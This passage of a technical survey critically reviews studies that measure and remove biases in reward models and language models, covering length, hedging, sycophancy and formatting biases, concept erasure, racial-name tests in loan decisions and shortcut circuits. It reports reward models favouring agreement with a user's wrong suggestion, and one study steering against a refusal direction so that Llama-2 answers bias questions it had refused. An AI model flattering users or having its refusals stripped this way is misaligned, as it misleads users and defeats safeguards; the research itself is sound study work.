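The DeBERTa model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% came from a preference for long ones. Removing the direction eliminated this preference, and the model then did no better than guessing. The four newer models have the opposite bias, toward short solutions. Their developers trained them on data meant to eliminate the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. It is reasonable for a model to prefer a concise solution to a padded one, but not to prefer a wrong solution because the correct one is long.

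Hedging had a larger effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the share of cases in which it scored higher than a wrong answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 30.6 points in the smallest Skywork model. After they removed a hedging direction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points in all five models.

The results for position were mixed. On multiple-choice maths questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy depended heavily on the correct option's position, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Removal cut this to 4.3. For Skywork's Llama model, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before removal and 7.7 after.

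A length direction found on maths problems may also represent something different on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, removing this direction lowered the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in the Ai2 model. The Ai2 model penalised padding in maths solutions but gave higher rewards to longer responses in general, so even a single model's length bias can differ between tasks.

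### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure removes a direction from a model's activations to keep linear classifiers from detecting a property. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. One round is often not enough because classifiers can still partly detect the concept from other directions.

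The reason is that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In the worked example from the section on measurement, removing the LDA direction leaves the groups separated along the other axis, with an AUROC of about 0.63. Removing the difference-of-means direction makes the group averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

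*LEACE* (2023) derives the edit that achieves this with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a concept with two values, it comes to

h′ = h − d̄ (d̄ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (d̄ᵀΣ⁻¹d̄)

where d̄ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance of all the activations and μ their average. The fraction reads how much of the concept an activation contains, using the LDA direction, and the edit then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. If all entries have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations, the formula reduces to ordinary projection, as *MidSteer* (2026) also shows for steering.

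After this edit, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. This guarantee applies to the distribution used to fit the edit and may not hold on new data that differs from it. It also doesn't cover nonlinear traces, such as the differences in spread described earlier. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) can remove those too, but the concept becomes hard to recover only as the method discards more dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that two earlier nonlinear methods reduced accuracy on the main task to nearly chance in one set of tests.

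When a reward model is edited at its final activation, nonlinear traces hardly matter, because only a linear score follows. The guarantee for linear scores has a more important gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the averages are equal, because AUROC depends on rankings. Suppose formatting raises the reward by 1 in nine pairs out of ten and lowers it by 9 in the tenth. The average effect is zero, but people use reward models to choose between responses, and this one would choose the formatted response 90% of the time.

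Shrinking a direction in a model's activations does not erase the information it carries. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), an edit that only shrank some directions left the AUROC of newly trained probes unchanged at 0.928, because a new probe can compensate with larger weights. A reward model's weights stay fixed, so shrinking a direction still reduces its influence on the reward.

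### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, which a linear edit can reduce. They contrast these with "high-complexity" biases, and their main example is agreement with the user. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, the models gave the suggested answer the highest reward in 24% to 63% of cases.

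Removing an agreement direction had inconsistent effects. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0% in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a varied set of reasoning tasks, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% in the Ai2 model on maths questions. On questions the models had got wrong by themselves, agreement with correct suggestions usually fell, in one case from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals.

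The drop in helpful agreement is weak evidence for this. A reward model that ignored the user would keep its original wrong answers on these questions, so its helpful agreement would be near zero even if agreement were a simple linear feature. The cases where harmful agreement did not fall are stronger evidence.

The researchers also ran INLP and measured how well a classifier separated the groups before and after removing one direction. For length, the AUROC in the Ai2 model fell from 0.996 to 0.509. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. The researchers attribute this to length occupying several directions, but INLP can also leave the groups separable if it removes the wrong direction. For sycophancy, the AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before removal.

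These figures are not comparable because the sycophancy classifier had a harder task. The length classifier distinguished long responses from short ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one. A low AUROC on the sycophancy task suggests that the two kinds of agreement look similar in the final activation. Agreement itself could still be easy to detect, and the difficulty would be that the model must treat it differently depending on whether the user is right.

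The other resistant bias is style. For each response, Fein and colleagues measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with several others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that no single direction could correct this bias. Their INLP results do not clearly support that, since removing one direction reduced the AUROC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, similar to the result for length.

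A bias can also span several directions and still be linear. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good and flawed responses of nearly equal length. The flaws included citing fake authorities and dropping necessary caveats. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly and averaged the displacement from the good response to the flawed one. They then removed all the resulting directions from the model's weights. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the share of pairs in which the good response scored higher rose from 46.5% to 82.9% for the targeted flaws and stayed at about 84% for the others.

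The edit subtracted α times the component of w along these directions. The best α was above 1 for all eight models and as high as 2.5. At α = 1 the directions have no effect on the reward, and above 1 their effect is reversed. So the most accurate models in these tests penalised the signs of a flaw rather than leaving them out of the reward.

### Splitting activations into features

Instead of averaging whole activations, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for formatting among the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one vector per feature:

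h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + constant

Training typically minimises

‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders have 131,072 features per layer for activations of 4,096 numbers. In the first ten layers, only about 34 to 50 features were active at a time.

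The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text, then delete the markup without changing a word. For each feature, they computed the difference in average strength between the two versions of each response. They rescaled the mean and variance of these differences, then ranked features by the mean divided by the variance. This favours features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently. Most of the top features were in layers 1–3. One of them responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

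To suppress formatting, they set the ten top-ranked features to zero as the reward model ran and replaced each activation with the decoder's reconstruction. They tested this on RM-Bench, which has three versions of every correct and incorrect response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In the Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. The table gives accuracy averaged over six Llama-based reward models.

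| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features suppressed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Suppressing the features narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 42 points to 30 with little change in Normal accuracy, but most of the style bias remained. This may be partly because RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown, while these features target only Markdown.

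The last row comes from a simpler method, which subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Its overall accuracy was close to guessing. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, but the comparison does not establish this, because the simpler method subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no Markdown. At the final activation, this would lower all rewards equally and change no rankings. In earlier layers, it gives plain responses unusual activations. Projection instead removes more from activations that contain more of the feature, and Fein and colleagues' results show that it can work without an autoencoder.

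The decoder's vectors may not be the best directions to remove, because a feature that detects an attribute well need not capture everything that varies with it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder-style network to detect attributes such as length and confidence, then edited the reward weights. Removing the decoder vector for an attribute raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 0.5 points on average, while removing the direction in which activations as a whole varied with the attribute raised it by 6.2 points.

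Sun and colleagues also took the ten features found in one Skywork model and suppressed them in other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. In Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Suppressing features chosen for Tulu itself had hardly changed Normal accuracy. The models seem to represent Markdown in similar ways but differ in how much their rewards depend on it.

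### When length and formatting are signs of quality

A complete explanation is often longer than an incomplete one, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Removing information about length and formatting might therefore make a reward model less accurate. RM-Bench cannot test this because it pairs every style of correct response with every style of incorrect response, so style does not predict correctness across the benchmark. Stable accuracy on Normal comparisons shows that a model can still judge content, but not whether style would have helped it judge ordinary responses.

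RewardBench 2 is a better test, and the losses there are small. Removing the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, with a larger drop in the Ai2 model, from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues consider losses under five points acceptable, which is generous given that only about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead reweighted the training data. Their main version raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 14.2 points, but lowered it by 14.0 points on Easy ones and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. A version with more detailed targets lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

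Fein and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by at most 0.2 points, so the length signal seems to have been of little use for this task. On open-ended requests, four of the five edited models chose responses that did better than the originals' choices in a length-adjusted comparison. The exception was the Ai2 model, whose choices won only 46.2% of the time.

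Training with an edited reward model gives similar results. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small chat models with an original and an edited version of the same reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses from 1 to 10. One model's responses grew from 274 words to 331 with the original and to 285 with the edited version, which also led to higher ratings (4.53 against 4.29). For the other model, the edited version led to shorter responses of equal quality. Removing the incentive to write more did not lower the ratings, which suggests that the extra words weren't valuable.

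Removal sometimes clearly destroyed useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high confidence and its ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model. But in its Llama model, where the correlation was already 0.35, full removal lowered it to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The 3-billion-parameter model that *HARVE* made much more robust also lost accuracy on Hard maths comparisons, falling from 36.2% to 28.9%.

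Removal can also uncover a signal, as in the hedging results, where a general penalty for hedging had hidden a more useful response to uncertainty. On academic questions, Skywork's Llama model originally gave the direct version of a correct answer a higher reward than the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the removal, it gave the direct version the higher reward 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% when it could not.

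Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the definition. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover all the underlying factors that are independent of a feature such as length. But thoroughness is not independent of length, so this definition would discard thoroughness too. They also consider learning from several raters without specifying which feature is spurious, and note that a spurious factor rewarded by all the raters would be indistinguishable from a genuine one.

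A correction that works on a benchmark can still cause problems in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. A penalty on every token is cruder than removing a direction, since it also lowers the reward for useful words. However, they also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to a related feature. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select responses, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the results.

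## Names and demographic cues behind equal decisions

The name on a mortgage application should have no bearing on whether the lender approves it, whereas length and formatting can be signs of a good answer. Swapping names is therefore a cleaner test than the notes about an advocate or an extremist that Xu and colleagues gave AI judges. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) borrowed the method from economists, who test employers for discrimination by sending them matching job applications under different names.

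### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of loan applications. Each application gave a name, a credit score, an income, a loan amount, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was one of 15 associated with Black Americans or one of 15 associated with White Americans. Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer chat model from Google, had to reply "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

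The model approved 409 of the applications with White-associated names and 407 of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name. The average margin, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", did not differ significantly either. However, names could raise the margin on some applications and lower it on others without changing the average much.

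The researchers averaged the displacement between the two applications' activations at the last token. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it in the last layer as a fail-safe.

Neither conclusion is well supported. Activations also grow with depth, and the displacement was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it did not grow relative to them. The final drop may come from rescaling, because Hugging Face Transformers, the software library they used, normally returns the last layer's activations after the model's final rescaling step. The cosine similarity between paired activations, which is close to 1 throughout, also dips slightly in the last layer, when it should rise if the model were removing the difference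 there.

Equal decisions are compatible with unequal activations because the decision depends on only one direction in the last layer. After the final rescaling, the margin is

M = (u(A) − u(B))·h

where u(A) and u(B) are the rows of the output matrix for the two letters. As with reward models, only the part of a displacement that lies along this one direction matters, and a small shift there changes only decisions that were already close. So the model doesn't need a special mechanism for suppressing race to produce equal approval rates. Tripathy and Buckmann credit the equal rates to tuning, but the base model can't confirm this because it approved every application.

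### Pushing decisions along the name direction

Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether the average displacement could change decisions. They used 100 pairs of applications, in which the model had approved 32 with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They multiplied the displacement by up to 40 and added it at one layer.

| Applications | Direction of the push | Decision change counted | Effect in Gemma |
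|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Towards Black-associated names | Approval to denial | Nearly all flipped at layers 18–24 with the strongest push |
| Black-associated name, approved | Towards White-associated names | Approval to denial | Small |
| White-associated name, denied | Towards Black-associated names | Denial to approval | Small |
| Black-associated name, denied | Towards White-associated names | Denial to approval | Small |

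The strongest push was about 40% of the activation's size, while actually changing the name moves the average by about 1%. As with the AI judges, the flips therefore don't show that the direction affects ordinary decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann describe the difference between the rows as a hidden bias against one group, because they think a model that treated the groups symmetrically would have similar flip rates in the first two rows. But the shifts in these two rows are in opposite directions. If moving towards Black-associated names lowers the margin, moving away from them raises it, and an approved application stays approved. The third row has the same problem, since its shift moves denied applications further towards denial.

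The first and last rows are a fairer comparison, but their flip rates also depend on how close the original decisions were, as they did for the multiple-choice cues. If the approvals were closer than the denials, an equally strong push could flip only the approvals. Reporting the change in margin would show whether the effect is asymmetric. Pushing approved applications with Black-associated names further in the "Black" direction would show whether the original name matters.

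The asymmetry reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names. This reversal is hard to explain if both models learned the same stereotype about creditworthiness. Approval rates were also nearly equal in Llama-3.1-8B. However, its flips are uninformative because steering disrupted the model so much that "A" and "B" together had a probability below 50%.

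In another test, the researchers took the average displacements from layers 40 to 46 and added each one at layer 24. The displacement from layer 46 flipped every approval at a multiplier of 10, whereas layer 24's own displacement needed a larger multiplier. They conclude that the late displacement is a meaningful signal and not accumulated noise. The result suggests that its direction can influence decisions, but not that the signal is stronger than layer 24's, because the late displacement is much longer and they did not adjust for length.

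### Names from the same group

Changing any name changes the tokens, so the activations would differ even if the model did not represent race. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore ran a placebo test in which both names came from the same group. The average displacement was much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the activations, and adding it to them flipped far fewer approvals. They conclude that differences between individual names are not enough to explain the main results.

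How much this establishes depends on what one averages. Suppose each name adds a vector to the activation, with one part shared by all names in its group and another part unique to the name. Let r be the length of the difference between the two groups' shared parts, and s the typical length of a unique part. If the unique parts are unrelated, the average squared length of a single displacement is

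- 2s² for two names from the same group
- r² + 2s² for names from different groups

Subtracting the squared within-group movement from the squared between-group movement leaves r², the part associated with the group. If a typical swap moved the activation by 10 within a group and 10.5 between groups, r would be √(10.5² − 10²), or about 3.2. Most of the movement would then come from changing the name, whether or not the group changed.

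Tripathy and Buckmann instead compare the lengths of average displacements, in which many of the unique parts cancel out. The between-group average compares one fixed set of 15 names with another, so even if r were zero, its length would be about s√(2/15), or 0.37s. For the placebo test, they report only that both names came from the same group. If the test drew both names at random from the same 15, more of the unique parts would cancel, and the average over 1,500 pairs would have a length of about s√(2/1500), or 0.04s. The placebo displacement could therefore be ten times shorter even if the model didn't represent race at all. A stricter test would divide each group's names into two fixed sets and compare those.

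The placebo steering has a similar weakness. The researchers did not rescale the vectors, so the shorter placebo vectors also changed the activations less. The test also cannot rule out effects from other differences between the names that correlate with race, such as their frequency, token count or implied social class.

Still, the placebo result makes it more likely that the model represents something the names in each group share. The researchers could not identify this shared property with sparse autoencoders, which found no features clearly related to race. They also found that new instructions or light retraining could make the model's decisions unequal.

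### Unequal outputs with small internal shifts

Approval rates sometimes differ by race. Bowen, Price and colleagues stated each borrower's race in an experiment on mortgage underwriting. The language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to the abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

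Outputs can also change a lot when activations barely change. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, had six models recommend films, books and games to users with a fixed history, changing only a cue such as "The user is a woman". They scored the change in the ranked list from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and the change in activations as 1 minus the cosine similarity. On average, the lists changed by 0.41 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and attribute, while the activations changed by at most 0.023. Users whose activations changed more did not reliably get larger changes in their lists. The average correlation between the two changes was at most 0.22 for any dataset and attribute.

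Lu and colleagues also removed a gender direction from two Qwen models. In the larger one, the internal difference on film recommendations fell by 87%, but the difference between the lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76. Lu and colleagues measured two conditions with the smaller model, and the lists became less similar in both. Perhaps the edit made the recommendations less stable in general. Comparing lists before and after a harmless change of wording, with and without the edit, would test this.

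### Clusters of preferred answers

Some models appear fair because they refuse to answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose which of ten groups was most likely to contain, for example, a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. They reduced refusals by steering against the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The share of questions that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 20% to 100%, and its answers showed which groups it tended to choose for each role.

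The researchers then tested whether these preferences were visible in the activations without steering. They took questions the model had refused and attached either the answer it preferred after steering, which they labelled biased, or one it did not prefer, labelled unbiased. They then ran both versions through the unsteered model.

PCA plots show separate clusters for the two versions at layer 1 for religion, layer 2 for race, layer 28 for age, layer 29 for gender and layer 31 for ability. Himelstein and colleagues also computed silhouette scores, which measure how compact and separate clusters are, from the full activations for each layer and social category. Separation was greatest in the first layer. They take the clusters as evidence that the model encodes discriminatory associations, but call for more experiments on how they vary with depth.

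The early separation probably reflects the words in the answers. If a model usually picks "Muslim" for negative roles, that word will occur often in the biased set and rarely in the unbiased one. The first layer can do little to combine the group with the role, so its activations can separate the two sets just by representing different words. The separation shows that the information is available to later layers, but not that the model has formed a preference. Lower scores in later layers don't show that a preference has faded, because other differences between the texts may have grown.

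A better test would use the same group names equally often in both sets, for instance by including, for each group, roles where the model prefers it and roles where it doesn't. The benchmark also includes a category with labels such as "Person A" and "Person B". If preferred and non-preferred answers separated just as well in that category, the clusters would not be specific to social bias.

### Correcting only when a detector finds bias

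Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, tried to detect biased answers before the model gives them. They mainly used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model has to answer who the secretary was. The correct answer is "unknown", because the text doesn't identify the secretary. Other questions include that kind of information, so a model can't do well by always answering "unknown".

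The method has three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier on the last token's activation before the answer, to predict whether the model will choose the stereotyped answer.
2. Take 110 ambiguous questions, append the unbiased answer to one copy and the stereotyped answer to another, and average the differences between their activations. The resulting vector points from biased to unbiased.
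3. When the classifier predicts a biased answer to a new question, add the vector at one middle layer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The classifier's labels depend on the model's answer, not on whether the question mentions a social group, so the classifier measures something closer to a cue's effect than to its presence. It was over 90% accurate in the middle layers. The added vector is as long as the average difference it came from, whereas the mortgage study multiplied its vector by up to 40.

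The table shows accuracy on BBQ without worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns give the bias score on ambiguous questions, where 0 means no bias and 100 means every answer follows the stereotype.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, vector always added | Accuracy, full method | Bias, original | Bias, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
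| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% | 5.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% | 10.3 | 3.8 |

Two Vicuna models also improved, by 24 and 14 points. The table omits them because the paper reports identical figures for the two models when the vector is always added, which looks like a copying error.

The detector clearly matters. Always adding the vector lowered accuracy in Llama-3-8B and Mistral, perhaps because it pushes the models towards "unknown" even when the text contains the answer. The bias score can't reveal this problem, since it is

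(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers naming a group − 1)

on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is always correct. A model that always answered "unknown" would have no measured bias.

However, the researchers trained the detector on four fifths of their BBQ examples and then evaluated the method on the whole benchmark, so results on other benchmarks are more informative. On UNQOVER, another set of ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 7.0% to 19.7% in Llama-2-7B. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model finds the stereotyped version of a sentence more probable, Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. Accuracy on general knowledge and science questions hardly changed.

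In Llama-2-13B, detectors trained on one social category, such as age or religion, were usually at least 90% accurate on that category but mostly 65% to 80% accurate on others. The vectors for different categories nevertheless had cosine similarities above 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents fairness similarly across categories, but the vectors may instead be similar because each compares "unknown" with an answer that names someone, whatever the category.

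### When a model fails to represent race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a case where representing race more strongly made a model less biased, whereas the methods so far treat an internal demographic difference as a warning sign or something to remove. The researchers compared base versions of Llama 3 with tuned versions, which they call aligned. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race.

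The aligned 70-billion-parameter model agreed with 8.1% of explicit stereotypes, compared with 49.6% for the base model. On implicit prompts, it associated "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model. Random matching would give 50%. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's rate fell to 38.5%.

To find out how the models understood "black" and "white", the researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. They took the activations of these words from implicit prompts and inserted them into the question "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color." They then computed

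race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

averaged over the layers from which they took the activations. A positive score means that the activation suggests colour more than race. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the score was 0.19 for the aligned version and −0.02 for the base version. For names, the aligned version scored −0.35, so it could represent race when the context was clearer.

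The researchers then replaced the activations of "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced the aligned 8-billion-parameter model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. The researchers also fine-tuned the early layers on ambiguous sentences paired with replies that treated the words as racial. This reduced implicit bias to 42.3% and agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%.

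Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest that representing race activates safety training that discourages stereotyped answers. The interventions fit this explanation but do not identify the mechanism. Replacing activations could also disrupt the word matching and move answers towards 50%, so inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would be a useful control. It is also debatable whether linking the colour black with negative words is racial bias. The researchers count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, regardless of what the model represents internally.

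Despite these doubts, the experiments are a good reason not to treat every demographic displacement as harmful. A model may need to represent race to recognise that a question invites a stereotype, and a debiasing method that removed this information could make the model's answers worse. Researchers who judged these models only by how strongly they represented race would have preferred the aligned model on the implicit prompts, where its answers were more biased.

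The direction of a displacement matters too. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that alignment shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, but shifted those of gender and race towards higher chances. A model's internal associations can also differ from its answers. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models internally associated florists and nurses with women, but often answered "male" when guessing a worker's gender from an unclear image. Erasing the internal association might not correct those answers.

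## Shortcuts and cognitive-bias wordings

In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a spurious feature because that feature predicts the labels in the training data. However, a model does not necessarily use every such feature. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface features that predict the labels in MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They had a language model edit out each feature without changing the correct label, then checked whether a classifier's prediction shifted. The classifier BERT depended on nine of the features, and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. Neither model relied on the feature of having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was about 10.

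### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a shortcut in the training data by including one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The paper calls them the good actor and the bad actor.

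When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the bad actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% with the original name to 33% with the good actor's name. When 1% of the reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

To find out how a name affects the predicted label, the researchers used path patching on 200 positive reviews. They paired each review containing the bad actor's name with a control copy containing a random name of the same gender and token count. For each attention head and MLP, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution in the control copy and measured how much the gap between the two labels' logits changed. One head in the last layer had the largest effect, followed by two in the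 layer before. The researchers call these label heads. In a second round of patching, they found that the label heads' input came mainly from the MLP in the first layer.

This suggests that the first MLP adds information about the actor to the activations of the name's tokens, and that the label heads at the last token then attend to the name and copy over information that favours one label. To test this route, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted only these signals from the bad-actor version into positive reviews with random names. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, whereas changing the name itself lowered it to 63.5%. The route accounts for a little over half of the name's effect.

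They then disabled the label heads. The accuracies before disabling in this table follow from the changes they report.

| Review | Actor named | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Bad | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive | Good | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Good | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Bad | 88.7% | 74.8% |

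The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. The model also lost accuracy when the name matched the label, as expected, because the name had been helping it predict the label. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the good actor in negative reviews, so some other component must be responsible for part of that shortcut.

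The experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues shows that the model leans towards a label early, and that this leaning often outweighs the rest of the review. They draw the stronger conclusion that the model decides on a label before it has processed the whole review. In their example, a viewer starts a Morgan Freeman film excitedly but dozes off. The activation at "Freeman" already contains information that favours "positive", and it cannot reflect the dozing, which comes later. But the label heads act at the last token, after the entire review, where other heads can still contribute evidence from the later words.

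The circuit may also be neat partly because the names were planted. When the researchers planted fewer of them, the circuit involved more components, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from a random one. Shortcuts that models learn from ordinary text may therefore be harder to locate.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that was not deliberately planted. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model may favour "frog" because frogs and amphibians often occur together. When six open models were compared on pairs of words, they favoured the right word on 92% to 97% of prompts without a negation, but on only 45% to 58% of prompts with a negation, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" moved the logits towards the right word in at least 95% of cases, though often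 not far enough to change the answer.

The researchers then blocked late attention by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. They chose the best layer for each model using these same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, late attention seems to promote a shortcut over information the model has already computed.

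### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used surface cues that they could prove irrelevant in *Confidence Without Cause*. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m², and asks for the kinetic energy. Three more versions change only the area, to 20, 40 and 80 m². There is no clean version that omits the floor area, so the comparison is between different values of the cue rather than its presence and absence.

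The 155 problems contain three types of cue:

- a physically irrelevant quantity, such as the floor area
- a distractor in the same units as the answer, such as the torque of a separate machine
- the relevant quantity itself in different but equivalent units, such as 200 W or 0.2 kW

Algebra software confirmed that the detail does not appear in the formula for the answer in the first two types, and that the versions are exactly equivalent in the third.

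The researchers measured how much the cue could lower the probability of the correct answer:

S = largest value of [log p(answer | first version) − log p(answer | other version)]

A problem counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by at least 39%. Qwen2.5-7B solved all four versions of the floor problem, but S was 1.03. Of the 140 problems, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25 were sensitive for both.

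S does not always measure confidence in an answer the model would give. In one of the most striking examples, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m and an unrelated machine's torque changes from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m. S is 10.03 for Qwen, but the scored answer's initial probability was only about 10⁻²⁰, and Qwen got every version wrong. Its answer was 13.86 for the first version and 6.84 with the 6.9 distractor, which is much closer to the correct value.

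A linear probe on the last prompt token at layer 18 of 28, averaged over the four versions, predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. This is closer to detecting a cue's effect than its presence, because every version contains a cue and a separate probe for the cue's value did little better than chance (0.532).

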